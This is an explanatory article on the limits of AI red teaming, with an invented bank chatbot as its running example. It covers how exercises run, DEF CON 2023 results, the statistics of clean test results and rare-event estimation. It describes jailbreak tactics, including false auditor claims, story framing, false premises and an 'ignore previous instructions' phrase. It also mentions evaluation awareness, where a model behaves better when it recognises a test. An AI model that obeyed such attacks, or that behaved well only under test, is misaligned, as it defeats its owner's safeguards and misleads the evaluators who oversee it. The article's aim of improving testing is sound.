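# The limits of AI red teaming: subjective judgement, dependence on designers, and unrealistic test conditions

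## What AI red teaming is and how an exercise runs

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. The system may be a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to whatever a user types (the prompt), or a product built around one. The attackers try to get it to do things its owner does not want, such as leaking private data or giving dangerous medical advice, and the owner then fixes what it can. By mid-2024 every major developer claimed to do some form of red teaming, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety.

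### From war games to language models

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy would.

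In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested extending red teaming to AI and raised the question of which lessons from earlier exercises would carry over. Microsoft set up an AI red team the same year, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025). Language models became a main target in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write test cases for another, and the AI company Anthropic published 38,961 attacks alongside *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In October 2023, a US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...".

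Red teaming changed when it moved from computer networks to chatbots. A network red team that sets out to copy a company's payroll database can tell at the end of the exercise whether it succeeded. The flaw that let it in is usually a specific mistake, such as a badly configured access control, and a small code change often fixes it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such flaws with the failures of AI models, which people do not predict and often cannot explain afterwards, and notes that the models' best-known weaknesses frequently have no known fix.

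People also disagree about whether a given output is a failure. A chatbot that prints a stranger's card number has plainly failed, but it is less clear whether one that gives brisk, slightly misleading advice to a customer in debt has. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counts what it means to "break" a model among the field's unsettled questions.

### The steps of an exercise

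Ofcom divides a red-teaming exercise into four stages: assemble a team and set objectives, write attacks and enter them, analyse which ones produced harmful output, and act on the findings. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives more space to the preparations, and most of the decisions are made before the first attack.

Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot in its app. (The bank and its numbers are invented.) The chatbot runs on a language model that the bank rents from a developer. It answers questions about loans and fees and can look up the logged-in customer's balance.

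An exercise's designers choose its harms, instructions, attackers, setting and scoring. They start with the harms. Ofcom distinguishes open-ended exercises, which look for any surprise, from targeted ones. The bank's designers choose a targeted exercise with two harms: revealing one customer's data to another, and giving false advice about money. They do not test whether the chatbot serves customers worse when they write in Polish. This choice of harms already limits the exercise's coverage, which is how much of the range of possible harms and attacks it could find.

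The designers next set out a threat model, a stated assumption about who attacks, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For the data leak, the designers imagine a fraudster with his own account at the bank, a laptop and a few free evenings. For the false advice, they imagine an ordinary customer who means no harm and asks a confused question. CSET uses a break-in at a bank branch to show why this step matters. Managers who worry about burglars will give their red team lockpicks and rope, while managers who worry about a con artist talking an employee into opening the vault will provide personnel files. The tools they provide determine which tests the team can run.

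Instructions tell the attackers how to act on the threat model. *Reality Check* (2025) calls for detailed directions, rules of engagement, and a rule for recognising a violating output. The bank tells its attackers to obtain any fact about an account that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer, and forbids them to touch its other servers.

The attackers are the people or programs that carry out the attacks in the exercise, and the real attackers are the fraudsters they stand in for. Designers can recruit security specialists, subject experts, or crowdworkers paid by the hour. Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 domain experts to test GPT-4, and that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work. Automated attackers are often language models. Such a model writes a prompt, reads the reply, and rewrites the prompt until something works or the budget runs out. The bank hires five specialists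 for two weeks and leaves a program running overnight.

The designers then choose the target, which is the exact model or system to attack and, most importantly, the safeguards it has. Safeguards against harmful use include refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and bans. Ahmad and colleagues compare four options, from an early model without any safeguards to the finished product in public use. Testing an early model shows what the system can do without safeguards, but not how the released version will behave. The finished product has all its safeguards in force, including detection and enforcement, but by then users already have it. The bank chooses a copy of the chatbot with its filters switched on, connected to invented customer records.

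The attackers adapt their requests as they go. One asks for a stranger's account balance, then claims to be an auditor after a refusal, then puts the request in a story. If the story works, it is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. When one kind of phrasing looks promising, the attackers spend the rest of their time on it.

A judge, which can again be a person or a program, decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge can easily check for the leaked balance by comparing the reply with the invented records, but assessing the false advice requires deciding how misleading "you probably won't be charged" is. Some judges mark outputs as either safe or unsafe, and others use graded scales. CSET surveyed 18 tools that can run such tests and found that more than half used an AI model for the scoring.

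The bank's managers can receive the results in three forms. The most detailed is a list of failures, with the prompt, the reply, the type of harm and a rating of its severity. The easiest to quote is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. If the designers set 50 goals and the attackers reached 6, the rate is 12 per cent. Ofcom counts prompts instead of goals. If the overnight program sent 4,000 prompts and 40 of them worked, its rate on that count is 1 per cent, so the rate means little unless readers know what was counted. The third form is the time or money it took to break the target, such as eleven hours of a specialist's work for the first leaked balance. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after long exchanges, such as those of more than 20 interactions, because ordinary users seldom go that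 far.

The last stage is repair. The bank can add a filter, ask the developer to retrain the model, remove the balance look-up, or delay the launch. Ofcom heard that firms find this stage difficult and that some skip it because they are eager to release. A careful owner attacks the repaired system again, since an update can create new vulnerabilities or weaken an old fix.

Red teaming takes a fair amount of work. Ofcom estimated that a fictional exercise, in which a social media company tests a chatbot for eating-disorder content with 10,000 prompts, would take 143 person-days. Only 55 of those days are spent running the attacks. Planning takes 43, and analysis and writing up take 45.

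### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed list of test items that every model answers in the same form. The industry group ML Commons released one in 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. The bank could use it to compare two models before renting one. Red teaming is bad at such comparisons because attackers tailor their attacks to each target. But a general benchmark would not test the bank's own balance look-up. Microsoft similarly argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of its own work, that red teaming should go beyond benchmarks of a model and emulate real attacks on the whole system.

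Capability elicitation means finding the most a model can do. A developer who wants to know whether a model could write convincing scam emails would remove its safeguards and try to get its best performance. A red team would test whether a scammer could get those emails out of the model with the safeguards on. CSET notes that people often use "capability elicitation" and "red teaming" interchangeably. It suggests that exercises meant to test safeguards should always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

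AI red teaming most closely resembles penetration testing. The bank's penetration testers would look for exploitable flaws in the servers and software around the chatbot. Red teaming in the older security sense is broader and examines staff and procedures as well as technology. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," one security practitioner told Singh and colleagues; it was to tell people that they needed a risk assessment. By that standard, much of what is now called AI red teaming is rather narrow, because it consists of typing prompts into a model. Sinha and colleagues point out that real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI.

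### DEF CON, 2023

The largest public exercise until then took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Its organisers described it in a Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 randomly ordered challenges as they could. They tested language models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Independent judges awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

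The challenges show how broadly "failure" can be defined. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, participants in one challenge had to extract a hidden credit card number. In others, they had to make the model get a sum wrong, say that an imaginary mountain range was real, or claim that some group of people is less valuable than others. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations containing 164,208 messages. They submitted 6,384 of those conversations as successes, and the graders accepted 2,702, which is 42 per cent of submissions and about 15 per cent of all conversations.

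Success varied widely by challenge. ITPro Today, reporting on the organisers' later analysis, gave acceptance rates of 76 per cent for bad maths and 61 per cent for invented geography, against 20 per cent for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, then a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Questions with a false premise succeeded much more often. One contestant asked what it meant for the world economy that Qatar was the biggest producer of iron, and the chatbot answered as if this were true.

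By those figures, chatbots in 2023 were easier to lead into mistakes than into cruel answers, at least for people with under an hour to try. The figures cannot be used to rank the eight systems. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied products with extra layers of protection, and the data did not label conversations by company. Participants also spread their effort unevenly, holding 2,350 conversations about the credit card and 191 about overcorrection, in which a model treats a minority and a majority group inconsistently. The scoring may explain part of the lead for maths, since contestants could check a sum before submitting it but had to guess whether a judge would find an answer apologetic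 enough.

The format changed the following year. Shea-Blymyer describes in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that participants now had to find flaws missing from the target's model card. A model card is a published summary of what a model is for and how it performs. Judging was still not simple, and AI Village had warned in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that "fuzzier definitions around bias and harms" would lengthen reviews and add to the backlog of reports.

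### Where choice and artificial conditions enter

Designers have a lot of freedom in how they set up an exercise. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen dimensions along which the instructions differ. Some instructions leave harm undefined, while others include a taxonomy with criteria for each category. Attackers get thirty minutes in some exercises and two weeks in others, and some exercises require licensed professionals while others accept anyone. The instructions for two exercises may have almost nothing in common even when both test the same system for the same class of harm.

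In the bank's case, people chose the two harms, the imagined fraudster, the wording of the goals, the five specialists, the two weeks they had, the version of the chatbot, the judge, and the denominator of the success rate. Managers then chose which failures to fix. Other competent people could have made each of these choices differently, which is why CSET calls red teaming "highly subjective".

The artificial conditions come mostly from the target and its surroundings. The bank's test copy has invented customers, and no fraud department watches it or closes suspicious accounts. Exercises that test hacking ability often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks, instead of a company's live network. If the bank had tested only the rented language model, it would have run a single-model test, which leaves out the other models, tools and systems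 that an attacker or user would combine with the target. The hired specialists stop after two weeks, while a fraudster can keep trying. The model may also be able to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave better in the test. Each of these conditions can make the result differ from the deployed risk, the harm to be expected from the chatbot as the bank releases it and as customers and criminals use it.

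## What a discovered failure proves and what a clean result proves

Suppose the bank's exercise had none of these defects. The test copy behaved exactly like the released chatbot, the judge never made a mistake, and the attackers' prompts were a fair sample of what customers and fraudsters would type. The exercise would still prove more if it found a failure than if it found none. If one specialist extracts a stranger's balance and a colleague repeats it, the bank knows that the chatbot can leak. If nobody extracts one, the bank has a clean result and knows only that leaks are not very common.

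Programmers have long known about this asymmetry. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Dijkstra allowed an exception: if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a programmer can try them all. Nobody can try every possible input to a chatbot. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2, an old and small language model, has about 10^47 possible sequences of just ten tokens, the words and word fragments that such models read and write.

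Yang and colleagues note that finding an input that makes a model fail does not establish how often the model fails. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a prompt that leaks an account balance once may be refused the next time. The bank would have to send the same prompt many times to learn whether it works every time or once in a thousand tries.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how much behaviour varies from run to run. Nine language models carried out customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company. Khurdi restored the company's database before each run and checked it afterwards for irreversible changes that the task did not authorise. In 2,128 runs, no model did damage every time it attempted a given task. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. A single test run would have an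 84 per cent chance of missing this problem, and a tester would need about 18 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A failure can therefore be real even if it does not recur on the next attempt. Khurdi wrote the tasks so that damage would be fairly frequent, so these rates do not apply to ordinary office work.

### The rule of three

The strength of a clean result depends on the number of trials. Suppose that each of n trials fails with the same unknown probability p, and that no trial affects another. One trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n do with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

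(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Suppose the bank repairs its chatbot, sends it 10,000 prompts, and sees no leak. The upper bound on its leak rate is then 3/10,000, or about one leak in 3,300 prompts. If the true rate were higher, the test would come back clean less than one time in twenty. But the chatbot could still leak at a lower rate. One that leaks once in 10,000 prompts on average would pass this test 37 per cent of the time, and one that leaks once in 100,000 would pass 90 per cent of the time. To lower the bound tenfold, the bank would need to send ten times as many prompts and again see no leak.

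The rule became known through medicine. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in JAMA. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of its examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, so the new agent could still cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. They advised using it only for more than 30 cases, because the approximation is poor for small numbers. With five clean trials, 3/n gives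 60 per cent, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 45 per cent.

The rule of three gives an upper bound rather than a best guess. Winkler and colleagues show how much the conclusion depends on what people believed beforehand. From the same 167 patients, someone who initially treats every rate between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely again arrives at a bound of about 1.8 per cent, while someone who expects the new agent to be roughly as risky as the old one arrives at 0.11 per cent. The bank's managers also have expectations about leaks before testing, which the rule of three leaves out.

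### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates the evidence from the starting belief. She compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the first, the risk is elevated, and each trial produces harm with probability p_u. Under the second, the risk is acceptable, and the probability is a smaller number, p_s. In her examples p_s is half of p_u, since a 50 per cent reduction is what safety reports most often claim. After n independent trials without harm, the likelihood ratio is

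[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting one if the risk is elevated, divided by the chance of getting one if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the risk is elevated by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable.

If a manager initially thinks a harm rate of 1 per cent is as likely as 0.5 per cent, each clean prompt multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995. After 138 clean prompts, the odds have fallen from 1 to 0.5, which is a 33 per cent chance that the risk is elevated. After 458, the odds are 0.1 and the chance is 9 per cent. Clean prompts are much weaker evidence when harm is rarer. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, 520 clean prompts lower the odds only to 0.77 and the chance to 44 per cent.

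To reach a target ratio τ, a tester needs roughly −ln τ / (p_u − p_s) clean trials. Kaur tabulates the exact numbers:

| Change in the odds | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.001% against 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row applies depends on how serious a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds that a model is safe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the hundredfold change. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, that takes 915 prompts, which most developers could run in an afternoon. At 0.01 per cent, it takes more than 92,000.

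A finite testing budget limits how far a clean result can change the odds. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change them on a fixed budget. She assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials. Within that limit, clean trials can halve the odds only if the harm rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would multiply the odds by only 0.61.

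The boundary depends on how large a change is required and on the number of trials. For a tenfold change, the same formula gives about 4.6 in 100,000. The choice of 100,000 trials is also somewhat arbitrary now that programs can write prompts and score replies. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 replies to each of 313 prompts, or more than three million replies per model. If those had been independent trials, the boundary for a twofold change would have fallen to about 4 in 10 million, but they were not independent, because 313 prompts cover only a small part of what people might ask.

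Kaur calls her mathematics elementary and traces it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. She adds a way for testers to calculate, before sending any prompts, what conclusions a clean result could support.

### When a clean result outweighs a single failure

She finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. She measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. In a 520-prompt test comparing a harm rate of 1 per cent with one of 0.5 per cent, a clean result carries 3.78 bits and a single harmful reply carries 2.77.

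The expected number of failures explains why. If the risk is elevated, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful replies. If it is acceptable, they should produce between two and three. A result of zero is unlikely in either case, but it is about fourteen times less likely under the elevated rate. A single failure is also fewer than expected at either rate, so it too favours the acceptable rate, though less strongly.

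As harm becomes rarer, a failure comes to carry more weight than a clean result. For 520 prompts, the two carry equal weight at a harm rate of 0.133 per cent, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. At 0.1 per cent, a single failure carries 0.63 bits and a clean result 0.38. At 1 in 100,000, a failure carries almost exactly one bit and a clean result 0.004. A failure cannot carry more than one bit in that range because Kaur assumes that the risky model fails only twice as often as the acceptable one.

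Between the crossing rate and about twice that rate, a single failure points towards danger but is weaker evidence than a clean result. For failure rates of 0.2 per cent against 0.1 per cent, her formula gives 0.25 bits for the failure and 0.75 for a clean result. This band is narrow, and it moves to lower rates as trials are added, because the crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials.

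One failure still proves that failure is possible. Whether a model can fail at all is a different question from how two failure rates compare. To answer whether it can fail, Kaur gives a reproduced failure a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a failure that did not happen. If ε is 1 per cent, the ratio is 100. When the failure is rare, a clean result leaves the ratio near 1, because a model that seldom fails would probably have passed too. A bank that has promised its regulator that no customer will ever see another's balance needs to know whether a leak can happen. But if a bank is choosing between two chatbots that both sometimes give bad advice, it needs to compare rates, and for that purpose one bad answer in 520 may be reassuring.

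### Discrimination and attack success

So far the trials have been prompts from a fixed list. Kaur extends the formula to attackers who adapt by replacing the two harm rates with two probabilities for the whole procedure. q1 is the probability that the procedure produces a failure when the model's risk is elevated, and q0 is the same probability when the risk is acceptable. Each clean trial then contributes |log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]| bits, which she calls the procedure's discrimination.

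Suppose a team of specialists breaks risky models 90 per cent of the time and acceptable ones 10 per cent of the time. If the team attacks a model and fails, that result is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is risky, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. If risky models responded harmfully to 0.1 per cent of the prompts on a fixed list and acceptable models to 0.05 per cent, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide the same evidence.

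Another team might break risky models 90 per cent of the time and acceptable ones 85 per cent of the time, perhaps because its judge counts harmless replies as failures or its goals are so easy that any model will satisfy them. A campaign in which this team fails to break the model carries only 0.58 bits, and five such campaigns carry 2.92, still less than one from the first team. A successful campaign carries even less, about 0.08 bits. If both rates were 90 per cent, a campaign would carry no information about whether the model was risky, whatever its outcome.

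Both teams could advertise a 90 per cent attack success rate against risky models. That figure leaves out how often the same attacks succeed against an acceptably safe model. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

Software engineers studied a similar problem long before chatbots. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini define "testability" as the probability that a program fails under test if it contains at least one fault. A program with high testability that keeps passing its tests is probably correct, but one with low testability may pass for years while still containing a fault.

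To estimate q1, a tester needs a model that is known to have the problem. The bank could plant a leak in a second copy of its chatbot, hire new attackers, and see how often they find it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. CSET proposes including an unguarded version of the model in every test of safeguards, which would provide a reference model. Estimating q0 is harder because the tester must first establish that some model is acceptably safe. However, an upper limit on q0 is enough to calculate a lower limit on discrimination. The calculation also assumes that the target behaves in the test as it would in use, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests.

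### Eight test suites

Kaur applied the formulas to eight published test suites, ranging in size from XSTest, with 250 safe prompts, to a subset of SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions. She calculated their statistical power, which is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. If one model has a harm rate of 1 per cent and another 0.5 per cent, XSTest would detect the difference 15 per cent of the time, HarmBench (400 prompts) 19 per cent, AdvBench (520 prompts) 23 per cent, and the SafetyBench subset 59 per cent. The conventional standard is 80 per cent, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. But half of the suites meet that standard when the harm rate is 8 per cent.

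The suites are better at the simpler task of showing that one model's harm rate is not above some limit. A model with a harm rate of 1 per cent has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of passing AdvBench without a failure, and a 73 per cent chance of passing StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Keeping that chance under 5 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains.

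Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite, and the harm rates are assumptions based on published estimates. Two of the suites do not measure whether a model produces harmful text, since XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The percentages therefore cannot rank the suites by quality, but they show that a clean run on a few hundred prompts is decent evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred replies and very poor evidence about harms that occur once in ten thousand.

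A clean run on AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent on the rate of harmful replies, or one in 174, and developers could easily print that figure next to the words "no harmful outputs". Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which developers describe their models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### What the calculation assumes

The formulas require independent trials, but real prompts come in families. A test writer may take one idea, such as posing as an auditor, and phrase it in 25 ways. If the chatbot resists the first phrasing, it will probably resist many of the others, so the other 24 add less evidence than 24 independent prompts would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between replies within it. With families of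 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the bank's 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 0.1 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation, but more exact methods also show that clustering weakens a clean result.

The problem is worse with attackers who learn as they go. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different expert who knows nothing of the first attempt. The bank's program that rewrites prompts all night has also run far fewer than 4,000 trials. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

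A tester must also decide whether to count each prompt or each reply as a trial. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Four of 328 harmful prompts drew a response judged worse than a standard refusal, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. That number is needed to estimate how often users would receive a harmful reply to such prompts.

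Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced something harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74 per cent of the requests did so at least once. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 18 per cent. These are small models, but for any model, one refusal does not show that it will refuse the same prompt every time.

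The scoring rule must also stay fixed, because a harm rate is the rate at which a judge reports harm. If the bank's judge starts to count vague hints about a stranger's balance as leaks, the measured rate rises even though the chatbot has not changed. Kaur sees a use for this, since a more sensitive rule can raise a rare category above the boundary, where tests of practical size become informative. This helps only if the hints are related to actual leaks. A judge that makes mistakes adds a separate error that none of these formulas includes.

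What a clean result proves depends most on the assumption that test inputs resemble real use. Suppose that the chatbot leaks balances only when a customer writes in Polish, and that every attacker wrote in English. Ten thousand clean prompts, or even ten million, would then put no upper bound on leaks to Polish speakers. Testers could extend the result to those customers only if they had a separate reason to think that the chatbot treats both languages alike.

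Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because the real questions came from ordinary users and the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how good the imitation is. She thinks researchers should build one before making the benchmarks longer.

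### Getting more out of a clean test

Counting failures discards information, because a model may refuse two prompts but come much closer to answering one than the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt will produce the harmful behaviour, then extrapolates how the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of forecasts about misuse. Its forecasts of the single most dangerous prompt were too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so it does not solve the Polish problem.

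Other researchers deliberately make the rare failure more common. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals to produce an unsafe version and collect harmful replies from it. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply once in 10 attempts and the original would give it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, matched plain counting with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Yang and colleagues trained the unsafe version specifically for each rare event and reached events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the setting where they could best check the answer, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after they counted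 the computation used for training. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and devote more of the computation to half-written replies that seem to be heading towards harm.

Kaur writes that her boundary would move if someone found a way to elicit rare harms with effort that grew more slowly than 1/p, where p is the harm rate. Reducing the effort by a factor of 10 or 20 would shift the boundary only by that factor. But if the reduction grows as the event becomes rarer, the limit on rare harms is softer than her theorem suggests. The theorem would still hold, since it covers only trials that fail at the model's own rate. Comparing Angell's figures with Yang's gives a hint of such growth, but the comparison is loose because the two teams used different models and different events. Yang's larger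 model had about 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards.

Estimation methods can also produce false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several estimators on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often found no examples of the rarest events and estimated their probability as exactly zero. Others avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, which a cautious safety auditor might prefer.

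The two importance-sampling methods and Liu's method also estimate the risk for only one given prompt at a time, and someone still has to think of the prompt. All three need access to the model's internals. The developer has that access, but the bank only rents the model, so it has to keep counting failures.

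## How the designers' choices limit what can be found

Designers have to decide which failures to look for before anyone can count them. The bank's designers didn't include worse service for customers who write in Polish, so no attacker tried to find it and the judge had no rule for recognising it. The final report would be the same whether the chatbot served those customers well or badly.

An exercise depends on its designers to the extent that other competent people, testing the same target, would have designed it differently and got a different result. Much of this dependence comes from the designers' predictions. They list the harms they think could happen and would matter, and they base the threat model on who they expect to attack and the scenarios on how. If they predict a harm that never occurs, they waste some time and the report records how they spent it, but nothing in the report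 reveals that they failed to predict a harm that does occur.

### Why CSET calls red teaming subjective

CSET argues that a company organising a red-teaming exercise predicts how its model might affect the world, and that these predictions shape who joins the team, which scenarios the team tests, and what the developers do with the results. The findings therefore reflect the judgement of the people who made the predictions as well as the behaviour of the model.

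The argument also depends on the premise that competent people would make different predictions. If the designers at every bank listed the same harms, it would not matter which of them ran the exercise, although they could all overlook the same harm. CSET does not defend this premise, but the variety of instructions in past exercises makes it plausible.

CSET names four consequences, all of which could affect the bank. The bank's designers have a blind spot about Polish. They may give leaks priority over bad advice because a leak brings a fine. The goals may not match the testers' expertise, for example if security specialists must judge whether a remark about debt is misleading. And the testers may not resemble the people they stand in for, whether ordinary customers or highly skilled criminals. For example, five well-paid specialists are unlikely to ask the muddled questions of someone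 three months behind on a loan.

CSET adds that subjectivity is not necessarily bad. Somebody has to judge which harms matter, and the bank knows its customers better than the designer of a general benchmark does. The argument also does not establish how much the designers' choices change the results.

### An experiment on instructions

Feffer and colleagues reviewed past red-teaming exercises and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. They then measured part of the effect that designers' choices have on what red teaming finds, using a simulation that changed the instructions but kept the attacker and its method the same.

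The researchers started from the written instructions for five real red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A language model rewrote each text to ask for each of three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific named instructions for making a particular poison.

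One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them by a standard automatic method. The researchers tested all of them on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a valid result. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
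|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Level of detail about the harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% intermediate, 17.3% specific |

After seeing the results, Feffer and colleagues guessed that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may set off refusals. They also guessed at the reason for the U-shaped pattern by instruction length: short instructions leave the attacker free to choose its own approach, long ones supply plenty of material for a cover story, and medium ones restrict the attacker without supplying much material.

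The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the type of harm. Attacks aimed at psychological harm succeeded most often when the instructions were specific. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the success rate of attacks aimed at physical harm fell from 13.9 per cent with the broad wording to 5.3 per cent when the instructions named the poison, probably because developers guard heavily against such requests. Designers who tested only for the poison would have overestimated the model's resistance to attacks aimed at physical harm.

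The researchers estimated that changing the kind of harm requested in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17 per cent, those factors would raise it to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively.

That near-equality holds only among the five open models, which are fairly similar in how well they resist attack. When the researchers added a much better defended commercial model as a sixth target, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035, and the corresponding shift in the odds is a factor of about 5.7. A bank choosing between a weakly guarded and a strongly guarded model would see a far larger difference than any rewording of instructions produced in this study.

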